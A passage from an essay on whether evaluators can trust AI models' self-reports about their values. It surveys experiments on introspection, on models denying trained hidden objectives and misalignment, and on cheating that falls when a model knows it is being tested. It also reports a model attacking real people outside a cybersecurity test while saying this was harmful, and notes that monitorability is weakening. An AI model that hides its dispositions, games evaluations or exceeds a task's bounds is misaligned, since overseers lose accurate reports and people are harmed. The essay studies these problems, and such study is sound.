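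But the training also changed how the models behaved, so a retrained model could partly be describing the model as it was before. The gains were also narrow, and no set of training examples made self-reports more accurate in general. Blandfort and Pawar also used the training method from Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024), which teaches a model to predict features of its own next answer, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 46 to 74 percent correct on these questions, but its score for self-reports about general tendencies barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

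Their explanation is that a model computes its next answer in one pass through the network, so training can connect that computation to a report. But a rate across many situations exists only in how the parameters respond to one situation after another, so no single pass represents it. If this is right, values will be among the harder things for a model to report, because they too appear only across many situations.

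### Better results within one conversation

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models' statements matched their behavior much more closely under some conditions. They asked eleven models about themselves and then gave them four tasks. One set of questions came from a standard personality test, which measures broad traits such as conscientiousness. The other followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's intentions about a specific act best predict whether they will do it. Before a card game that rewards and punishes risk, for example, a broad question is whether the model sees itself as cautious, and a specific one is whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

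They ran each model in 54 settings that varied the randomness of its output, the wording of its background instructions, and other factors. The correlation measures whether a model acted more cautiously in the settings where it reported more cautious intentions, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's correlation compares one situation with another.

| Task | Report and behaviour in the same conversation | Report and behaviour in separate conversations | Behaviour in one kind of conversation compared with the other |
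|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

When the model could still see its answers to the specific questions, the average correlation between those answers and its behavior on the first three tasks was +0.40. This is within the range of roughly 0.25 to 0.50 that psychologists find between people's intentions and actions. Answers to the broad personality questions never correlated above +0.07 with behavior on these tasks. On implicit bias, the models that reported stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes followed stereotypes more. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

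Most of the agreement disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks. The correlation for one of Qwen's largest models fell from +0.72 to −0.14. The models' answers about themselves stayed fairly consistent in both setups, so unstable self-reports don't explain the drop. For sycophancy, which here means going along with other people's wrong answers, a model that had just answered questions about resisting social pressure behaved differently from one that hadn't, so its earlier answers were influencing its behaviour rather than predicting it.

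The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their behaviour in a separate conversation from the behaviour itself. When Kocielnik and colleagues did the same, nine of their eleven models showed no reliable agreement between what they said and what they did. The type of question explains some of the remaining difference. Models give general answers to a bare description of a situation, but they have more information to go on when asked about a specific act, as when Blandfort and Pawar gave them the exact test questions. Results for the same model can also depend heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the two models that stayed consistent across conversations in Kocielnik and colleagues' study, yet it falsely told Blandfort and Pawar that it would never drop a right answer under pressure in any exam subject.

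The most encouraging figure for an evaluator is the +0.53 for honesty across separate conversations. But that task tests whether a model's expressed confidence is reliable, which is quite different from whether it would deceive its developers. Kocielnik and colleagues also didn't ask models about AI systems in general, so generic answers might have predicted the models' behavior just as well. Their study supports building a track record for particular models on particular tasks, using specific questions asked in separate conversations. An evaluator who asks "Will you be honest?" and then tests honesty in the same chat may partly be measuring the effect of the question.

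Giving models detailed personas made their self-descriptions more stable from one conversation to the next, but it did not restore the link between self-descriptions and behavior in any model that had lost it. A company that customizes an assistant this way could easily get a more distinctive self-description without a corresponding change in the assistant's behavior.

### Moving the report without moving the conduct

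In all of these experiments, the questionnaire and the task used different prompts, which might cause some of the mismatch. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, avoided this problem by adding a pattern to the activations of four small open models, as in concept injection. They added the same pattern at the same strength while each model filled in questionnaires about risk or personality and while it played two gambling games, then checked whether both its answers and its play changed.

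Usually a pattern changed either what the model said about itself or how it played, but not both. Patterns built from descriptions of a risk-taking or adventurous person clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but shifted play in none of 40. Patterns built from the model's own bold and cautious choices shifted play in all 16 tests and had little effect on what the model said about itself. Patterns built from direct instructions to take or avoid risks seemed to shift both. But these patterns also contained simpler cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, and when the researchers removed those cues, only 32 percent of the effect on play remained.

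The researchers could make a model both describe itself as more risk-seeking and take more risks by combining a pattern that affected its self-description with one that affected its behavior. When they reversed one of the patterns, the model described itself as cautious while gambling boldly, or the other way round. This worked in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

These artificial interventions show that small models' self-reports can diverge from their behavior, but not how often ordinary training causes this. Atkinson and colleagues found that further training can make the two match, at least for simple preferences. Still, the steering results make it easier to see how a developer could reward a model for describing itself as honest without changing its behavior much. The results concern risk-taking rather than values, and they don't establish a track record for any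 model. They do support caution about relying on track records, because a model's self-reports and behavior may have matched so far without a common cause that would keep them matching.

### Asking about dispositions that researchers trained in

An evaluator can learn more from models that researchers have trained to have a known disposition. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing a gamble over a sure payment, without describing the habit in the training data. When asked about themselves, the models could often describe what they had learned to do.

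*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reran three of these experiments on open models. A model trained on risky choices correctly described its preference for risk every time. One trained to write insecure code reported this in 82 to 85 percent of answers, depending on the form of training. Models trained to trick a user into saying a secret word identified the word, or otherwise showed that they knew it, in 56 to 72 percent of answers. The researchers also activated one habit and asked about another, which gives a rough false-positive rate. In 10 to 22 percent of answers, the models claimed the habit they were asked about, although the intervention may have produced a little of that habit too.

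This suggests that models can accurately describe simple, newly trained habits, which are behaviour rather than values. It doesn't show how they do it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking, without any introspection. A model could easily learn a single word like "risky" along with the habit.

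They therefore made the facts harder to guess by training GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose on behalf of 100 characters with random preferences, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later borrowed. One character might care a great deal about a flat's ceiling height and dislike natural light. The models reported how much weight they gave each feature, and these reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller version. Models without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. When the researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

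The training also made the models better at reporting some preferences they already had, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's training had not produced broad gains. One possible reason is that a weight such as the importance of ceiling height affects every choice, including the ones a model only imagines making, while a tendency to give in to users 30 percent of the time doesn't affect choices in the same way. Model size may also matter. Atkinson and colleagues found that in a second family of models, too, only the largest one they tried reported its trained preferences accurately.

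The record covers preferences that a model applies on behalf of a fictional character, and those don't compete with the model's other preferences. Singh and colleagues add that fine-tuning experiments show which abilities training can induce, but not whether ordinary models have them. An evaluator could rely on such a record only for a model that had been through similar training.

### Do misaligned models admit it?

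Models that researchers have made broadly harmful are a better test of reports about values. Vaugrante and colleagues compared 15 versions of GPT-4.1, including the originals, the harmful versions and the repaired ones. Models that rated themselves as more misaligned tended to give more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The original models rated their misalignment as low, so they gave few false alarms, and they almost never chose a harmful option when asked what they would prefer to do. The models that understated their harmfulness were mainly the smaller repaired ones, whose self-ratings had improved more than their behavior.

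Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found many more mismatches. They trained six copies of an open Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad example, and measured how often each model gave at least one harmful answer when asked a test question ten times. They also showed each model descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and asked it 150 times which it resembled more.

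The models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100 percent of the time. This description was accurate, since they gave harmful answers to 87 to 93 percent of the questions. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but gave harmful answers to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the questions, respectively. An evaluator who relied on the models' choice of description would have passed the security and legal models, even though they gave harmful answers about as often as the first three.

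Even if harmless models always chose the aligned description, they would be only twice as likely to choose it as these six models. The ratio for misaligned models in general could be much higher or lower, because the six sets of training examples aren't a representative sample of the ways a model might go wrong. Other questions were slightly more informative. On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, the three models that denied being misaligned rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original model rated itself 0.04.

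Even when a model describes its own behavior accurately, the description may not show self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues showed the confessing models one of their own answers beside an invented alternative. The models recognized their harmful answers 88 to 99 percent of the time but identified their harmless ones at or below chance. The model trained on insecure code showed the opposite pattern, recognizing 97 percent of its harmless answers and 14 percent of its harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training on bad advice had given some models the character of a villain, who would naturally say he was one. If so, a model could confess truthfully by staying in character, without consulting its own dispositions.

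Specific questions may again work better than broad ones. In Bozoukov and colleagues' experiment, a closely related Qwen model trained on insecure code said in most of its answers that its code was insecure. Weckauff and colleagues' model had learned a similar habit but still identified with the aligned system. The experiments differ in other ways, but a model could plausibly report a habit it had practised thousands of times without connecting it to a word like "misaligned".

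### When a model has something to hide

Those models had not been trained to keep secrets, but in *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 hidden objectives and instructed it to keep them confidential. One objective was to pass a user's location to an outside address while planning a day trip. When they questioned the model afterwards, it never admitted to having a hidden objective.

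They then fine-tuned it on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it answered truthfully when asked whether its previous answer had been right. None of the examples mentioned hidden objectives. Yet the retrained model admitted to its hidden objectives in nearly every case, despite the same instructions to conceal them, and falsely confessed to having one no more than 1 percent of the time. It was less forthcoming when asked whether it had done anything harmful.

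This is probably the best evidence so far that honesty can carry over from answers a grader can check to answers the model has been told to falsify. It isn't yet evidence about values, because Li and colleagues put the objectives in the model's instructions. The model could report them by reading those instructions, and it did so whether or not it had managed to carry them out. A model that had acquired an aim during training would have no such text to read. The training also left the model just as able and willing to pursue the hidden objectives, so its honesty about them was no sign that it would behave well.

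Work on AuditBench, a set of 56 test models, comes closer to that harder case. Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess to it. The behaviours include opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and some could reasonably count as values. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) added a small trained component to such models so that they would report what they had learned, which exposed the hidden behaviours better than any other method the paper compared. Because these results come from models with the added component, they don't justify believing the same models without it.

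In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute question how to interpret models' wrong self-reports in such experiments. A model that denies a trained behaviour is lying only if it believes it has the behaviour. It might instead have learned the denial as a reflex, or not know that it behaves this way. They examined seven families of test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many of these models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose introspection the researchers found unreliable.

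Researchers built 13 models that seem to have access to their own secrets, because the models mention them in the reasoning they write before answering. One had learned to treat every user as a woman. It used feminine grammar when it translated a user's sentence into French, and its reasoning gave the user's sex as the cause. When asked directly about the user's gender, it answered that it had no information.

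These models are designed to lie when asked directly, so Cooney and colleagues tested four ways of detecting the lie. Another model that read their written reasoning scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods that relied on the models' activations or answer probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Reading the reasoning worked better partly because the researchers had kept only models whose secrets were visible there.

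Whether a model's false denial comes from ignorance or concealment makes a practical difference. Training like Li and colleagues' might get a model to disclose what it is hiding, but it can't get a model to disclose a disposition it has no information about. Blandfort and Pawar varied the incentives in their questions to find out which one caused their models' denials, but concede that they could not fully separate the two.

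## Would default trust in AI self-reports survive what we know?

If anti-reductionists are right and default trust extends to AI systems, a hearer may believe a model that says it would not deceive its developers, unless the hearer has an undefeated reason for doubt. Someone who has never read about language models might have no such reason, but the evaluator, who has read the experiments, may have several.

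### Two ways to lose a default

A dinner guest tells you that your soup is delicious. If you then see him pour it into a plant pot, you have evidence that he was lying. If instead his wife tells you that he praises everybody's soup, you have no evidence that he disliked yours, but his praise no longer gives you a reason to think he liked it. Philosophers call evidence that a report is false a rebutting defeater, and evidence that the source would have said the same thing either way an undercutting defeater.

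An undercutting defeater moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. If an evaluator put the probability that a model is aligned at 0.7 before hearing its reassurance, and then learns that any model would have given the same reassurance, they should return to 0.7. A rebutting defeater, such as catching the model in a lie, would lower the probability below 0.7. So an evaluator can lose the right to rely on "I value honesty" without any reason to think the model is dishonest.

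The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording of Presumptive Right mentions only defeaters that indicate the testimony is false or unlikely to be true. Read literally, this would let you go on believing the guest after learning from his wife that he praises all soup, which can't be what anti-reductionists want. Burge's wording is better because you lose the entitlement whenever there are stronger reasons not to accept the message, and the guest's habit of praising all soup is such a reason.

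### Training towards reassuring answers

The evaluator knows that post-training teaches a model what to say about itself, and that graders can reward "I value honesty" without knowing whether it is true of the model. This knowledge is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the report as evidence without suggesting that the model is dishonest. A developer who succeeded in making an honest model would have rewarded the same sentence.

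When a developer has published a description of the character it wants its models to have, as Anthropic has, an evaluator who is unsure about the speaker also knows that the developer wanted the model to give this answer.

*The Inconsistency Critique* describes a more general version of the problem under the name "credibility trap". Whether developers train a model to claim consciousness, deny it or express uncertainty, the training makes the model's answer suspect, so no training regime avoids the problem.

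That is too pessimistic about values. Plunkett and colleagues' training shaped what models said about their preferences as much as other training would, but it rewarded accuracy, and the models' reports became more accurate. Training undercuts a self-report when it would have rewarded the report whether or not it was true. Further evidence can therefore defeat this defeater, for example evidence that a developer rewarded a model's predictions about its own conduct only when they came true. Without such evidence, default trust is suspended for the statements that developers have most reason to want models to make.

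### Measured mismatches

The flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar measured is closer to a rebutting defeater. If a model reports that it breaks a rule 10 percent of the time, the bias is a reason to think the true rate is higher.

The bias isn't constant, since three of the twelve denials in the forbidden-tools test were accurate, so an evaluator can't correct for it the way Iizuka corrects for his fast clock. A statement like "I value honesty" also contains no number to adjust.

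This defeater also depends on the model. If an evaluator found that a particular model described its own conduct accurately across many tests, the average bias of other models would be a much weaker reason to distrust it. And most of the measurements concern habits in specific tasks rather than values.

A more worrying result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real outsider. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the target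 and the limits of the test.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it attacked in every run, even after sixteen additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models they compared, six frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

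The researchers asked the models about harm and the limits of the test, not about what they would do, so their answers weren't false predictions. The gap also depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. But many people would infer from "that would harm someone" that the speaker won't do it, and for these models the inference was bad. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. An evaluator who asks a model about its values is asking a direct question, and so may be testing the model where training worked best.

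### Awareness of being tested

An evaluator who has lost default trust in a model's self-reports because of how developers train models could try to restore it by testing the model's conduct. Test awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is evaluating it, makes this harder, mostly because it undercuts the evidence that would have supported the self-report rather than counting against the self-report directly.

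Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of test awareness and did not always put this awareness into words. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read a model's internal states. An investigator reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models.

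The score records that awareness shaped a choice, but not whether the model would otherwise have chosen something worse, so the result does not mean that 43 percent of the good behaviour was for show. This is cheema's objection to Anthropic's published assessment, which offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an evaluator knows that the audit is a less certain guide to ordinary use but not how much to discount it.

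One quick experiment suggests the discount could be large. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, it cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour (peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The result concerns a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But someone who had seen only the runs with the extra line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate in the others almost fivefold.

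In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective had a substantial effect in the opposite direction.

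So test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is, and an evaluator can't treat it as a reason to assume the worst. But if Hsu and Arnesen are right that what a model thinks is being tested matters more than knowing it is being tested, direct questions about values are especially open to distortion. A model asked whether it would deceive its developers will almost certainly know what its testers want to find out, whereas an agent halfway through a software task may guess wrong.

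Evaluators can look for test awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which was also the best way to catch lies in Cooney and colleagues' experiments. This method may become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the properties that let monitors, usually other AI models, use an agent's actions and reasoning to catch it misbehaving. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

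Test awareness weakens the evidence from good behaviour more than the evidence from bad behaviour. If a model behaves well while believing it is being tested, an evaluator can explain the behaviour by its values or by the test. A model might also attack a target because it thinks the target is simulated, but Mythos 5 said this about real people and gave bad reasons for it. For instance, it often concluded that the person it was attacking was an AI agent because of a file that human programmers who use AI assistants also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

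### Staying alert to trouble

Many anti-reductionists would say that the entitlement to trust was never unconditional. Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, defend default trust on the condition that the hearer stays alert to signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. This means that she would notice and respond to such signs if there were any.

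Goldberg motivates this condition with a character, Polyanna, who thinks the best of everyone. She believes what a speaker, Erika, tells her, and there happens to be no reason to doubt it, but she would have believed Erika even if there had been. Goldberg thinks Polyanna isn't justified, although she has no defeater. A hearer who meets the condition need not be suspicious or even attentive. In Goldberg's account, checking can happen unconsciously, as the hearer's mind compares what is said with what the hearer already believes and alerts the hearer only when they conflict.

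Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, argues that if the purpose of monitoring is to make beliefs reliable, hearers don't need it. Social norms make honest statements much more common than dishonest ones, so someone who believed everything would mostly be right. Drawing on lie-detection research, he adds that monitoring works well only where blind trust would too. His argument depends on how often speakers around us are honest, and nobody has established a comparable figure for models describing their values. Models also don't lose friends for breaking norms, as people can. Blind trust in models' reports would be reliable if most of them were true, but whether they are is what an evaluator is trying to find out.

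Goldberg and Henderson's condition is therefore worth keeping for AI, but it is hard to meet, as Lackey's walker with the alien diary shows. However vigilant she is, she doesn't know whether a shaky hand, a contradiction or a boast is a bad sign in such a diary, so she would probably not notice if it were unreliable. Goldberg and Henderson can thus agree with Lackey that she shouldn't believe the diary, without requiring positive reasons. But to become properly alert, she would have to learn how unreliable aliens write. If she knew that and the diary showed none of the signs, she would have a positive reason to believe it.

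Users of chatbots know more than the walker does. They have learned to distrust invented references and answers that contradict each other. Those are signs of factual errors, and there is no similarly well-known sign that a model is wrong about its values. Some older signs of reliability have also stopped working. Magnus points out that people who can write like physicists usually know some physics, so readers reasonably take an expert style as evidence of expertise, but chatbots can produce the style without the knowledge. He mentions two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked it whether the cases were real, it replied that it had checked the legal databases, which it could not access.

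That system is long out of date, but the lawyer's mistake is still easy to make. He thought to ask, but then took the chatbot's confident report about its own conduct as a sign that all was well. Goldberg's background check wouldn't have helped him much, because the chatbot's claim to have checked fitted what he believed about computers. An assistant's claim to value honesty similarly fits what most people believe about a polite assistant.

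### How much can a hearer filter out?

In a talk on ChatGPT, the philosopher Adam Carter was more optimistic. Drawing on Graham's idea that hearers filter what they are told, he suggested that users can get knowledge from an unreliable chatbot by throwing out its errors. Iizuka works out how good the filter would have to be. Let *a* be the probability that a statement by the source is true. Let *b* be the hearer's skill, meaning the probability that she believes a statement if it is true and also the probability that she ignores it if it is false. She then believes a true statement with probability *ab* and a false one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The probability that a statement she believes is true is

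*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If a source is right 60 percent of the time and a hearer's skill is 0.9, then out of 100 statements she believes 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 54 of her 58 beliefs, or 93 percent, are true. With a skill of 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin, she believes 30 true statements and 20 false ones, so her beliefs are only as accurate as the source, at 60 percent. With a skill of 0.4, a false statement is more likely to convince her than a true one. Her accuracy drops to 50 percent, and she would do better to believe everything.

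The formula is again Bayes's rule, but the likelihood ratio, *b*/(1 − *b*), comes from the hearer instead of the speaker. A skill of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, and a skill of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1. So a good filter can make a reassurance credible even when the reassurance alone is almost no evidence. In the earlier example, about 71 percent of the models that claimed to be aligned were aligned. An evaluator with a skill of 0.9 could raise that share to about 96 percent.

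Nobody has shown that people have anything like that skill with self-reports about values. Iizuka doubts that we can assume it for chatbots in general, because AI systems may not signal falsehoods as people do. The ELIZA effect could also lead users to apply the filters they use on people. Self-reports about values are a harder case, because a model trying to mislead would avoid whatever signals it expected the hearer to look for. A hearer might catch nearly all the clumsy falsehoods and none of the skilful ones, a difference that a single figure for *b* would not show.

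An anti-reductionist can answer that a hearer only needs to have the skill, not to know that she has it. This answer is consistent, and it might work for a user who happens to have the skill. It doesn't help the evaluator, who can learn the value of *b* only by testing the filter on self-reports whose truth she has established in another way. That testing gives her the evidence that local reductionists require.

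### Dismissing everything in advance

A hearer who rejects every self-report in advance would not notice if a model's reports were reliable, just as Polyanna would not notice if they were unreliable. So ignoring whatever models say about themselves is not clearly the sensible policy.

*The Inconsistency Critique* borrows two ideas from Goldberg to press this point. The first is that a hearer can wrong a speaker just by discounting what it says out of prejudice, even without harming it, so replying that machines can't be harmed doesn't answer the objection. The second is that we shouldn't rely on evidence contaminated by the prejudice in question. If researchers assume that self-reports are noise, they will design experiments and interpret results accordingly, then cite those results to justify the assumption. Even if dismissing all self-reports happens to give the right answer now, that policy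 can't adapt when the systems change.

Whether anyone owes a model a fair hearing depends on whether models are speakers in the relevant sense, and many philosophers deny that they are. The evaluator can leave this open, because dismissing a model's reports is also bad for the evaluator. If a model reports that it has learned to hide its errors, ignoring the report could be a serious mistake. The main defeaters, training towards reassurance and a bias towards flattering answers, are reasons to doubt a model's reassurances, but they give little reason to doubt an unflattering admission.

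The paper is less convincing where it treats the subject of a report as irrelevant to its credibility. Graders can check answers about chemistry far more easily than answers about honesty, so there is good reason to trust a model more on chemistry. The paper grants that facts and feelings really do differ in this way, but considers the difference less decisive than it looks. Its worry about contaminated evidence also applies less to values than to consciousness. Researchers such as Plunkett and colleagues designed experiments in which self-reports could have proved accurate, and some did.

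An evaluator can therefore disregard one kind of statement, such as reassurances from a model whose developer trained it to reassure, and still take self-reports seriously. This differs from prejudice because the evaluator can say what results would change the policy.

### The opening example under six theories

Suppose an ordinary user, before letting the model manage her email, asks it the same question the evaluator asked and gets the same answer. She knows nothing about post-training and has read none of the experiments. The table applies six theories to the user and the evaluator.

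| Theory | Basis for believing a speaker | May the ordinary user believe the answer? | May the informed evaluator believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Evidence that testimony in general is reliable | Perhaps, if a model's output counts as testimony | No, because training undercuts the answer |
| Local reductionism | Evidence about this speaker on this subject | No, she has none | Only with a checked record on values under pressure |
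| Reid | A natural tendency to tell the truth | No, though her own credulity may lead her to | No, unless evidence shows that training supplied a substitute |
| Burge | An intelligible message from a rational source | Yes, if the model is a rational source | No, because there are stronger reasons for doubt |
| Assurance view | A speaker who answers for what it tells her | Only if the model can answer for it | No, because the defeaters would cancel even a genuine assurance |
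| Hybrid view | A reliable speaker, plus some positive reasons | Only if the model's self-reports are in fact reliable and she has some reason to rely on them | The same, and her reasons must also outweigh the defeaters |

The entries in the evaluator's column are nearly the same, although the theories have little in common, because all of them allow defeaters and the evaluator has some. In *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, Smith gives a psychological reason to expect this. He argues that people can't help drawing on background beliefs and memories when they accept someone's word, so nobody believes a speaker on the speaker's word alone. An evaluator's background includes the experiments, and she can't form a belief about the model as if she had never heard of them.

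The evaluator's purpose narrows the gap further. Suppose she is writing a safety argument, a document that sets out why a model is safe enough to use. Even if Burge were right and she had no defeater, her entitlement would be of little use there. It would let her believe the model without giving reasons, but a safety argument has to give reasons that other people, such as regulators, can check.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real example of such an argument. It claims that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This matters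 because, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) puts it, a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

The Anthropic report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model's opinion can be useful in a safety argument even if readers don't trust it by default. If Claude points out a gap in the reasoning, readers can look for the gap themselves, as they would if the comment were anonymous. But if Claude only said that the assessment was sound, readers would have to take its word, and whether they should would again depend on its values.

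The theories do differ for the ordinary user, and Burge's is the most permissive. In a passage that Herbert quotes, Burge says that a defeater must be available to the hearer. Herbert takes this to mean reasons that she has and can access, so a user who has never heard of post-training keeps her entitlement. He notes that Burge's principle could also be read to cover reasons that a hearer could or should have had. Developers publish a good deal about how they train models and where their tests fall short, and someone about to give an AI system access to her email could reasonably look some of it up. On that stricter reading, she may lose her entitlement because of documents she never opened.

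Goldberg and Henderson would ask whether a user would notice if something were wrong, and she probably wouldn't. Under Lackey's hybrid view, whether she is justified in believing the assistant depends partly on whether it reports its values reliably, which she can't tell from the conversation. Suppose two users ask two assistants the same question, get the same reply and have equally good reasons for relying on it. If only one assistant reports its values reliably, only that assistant's user is justified in believing the reply.
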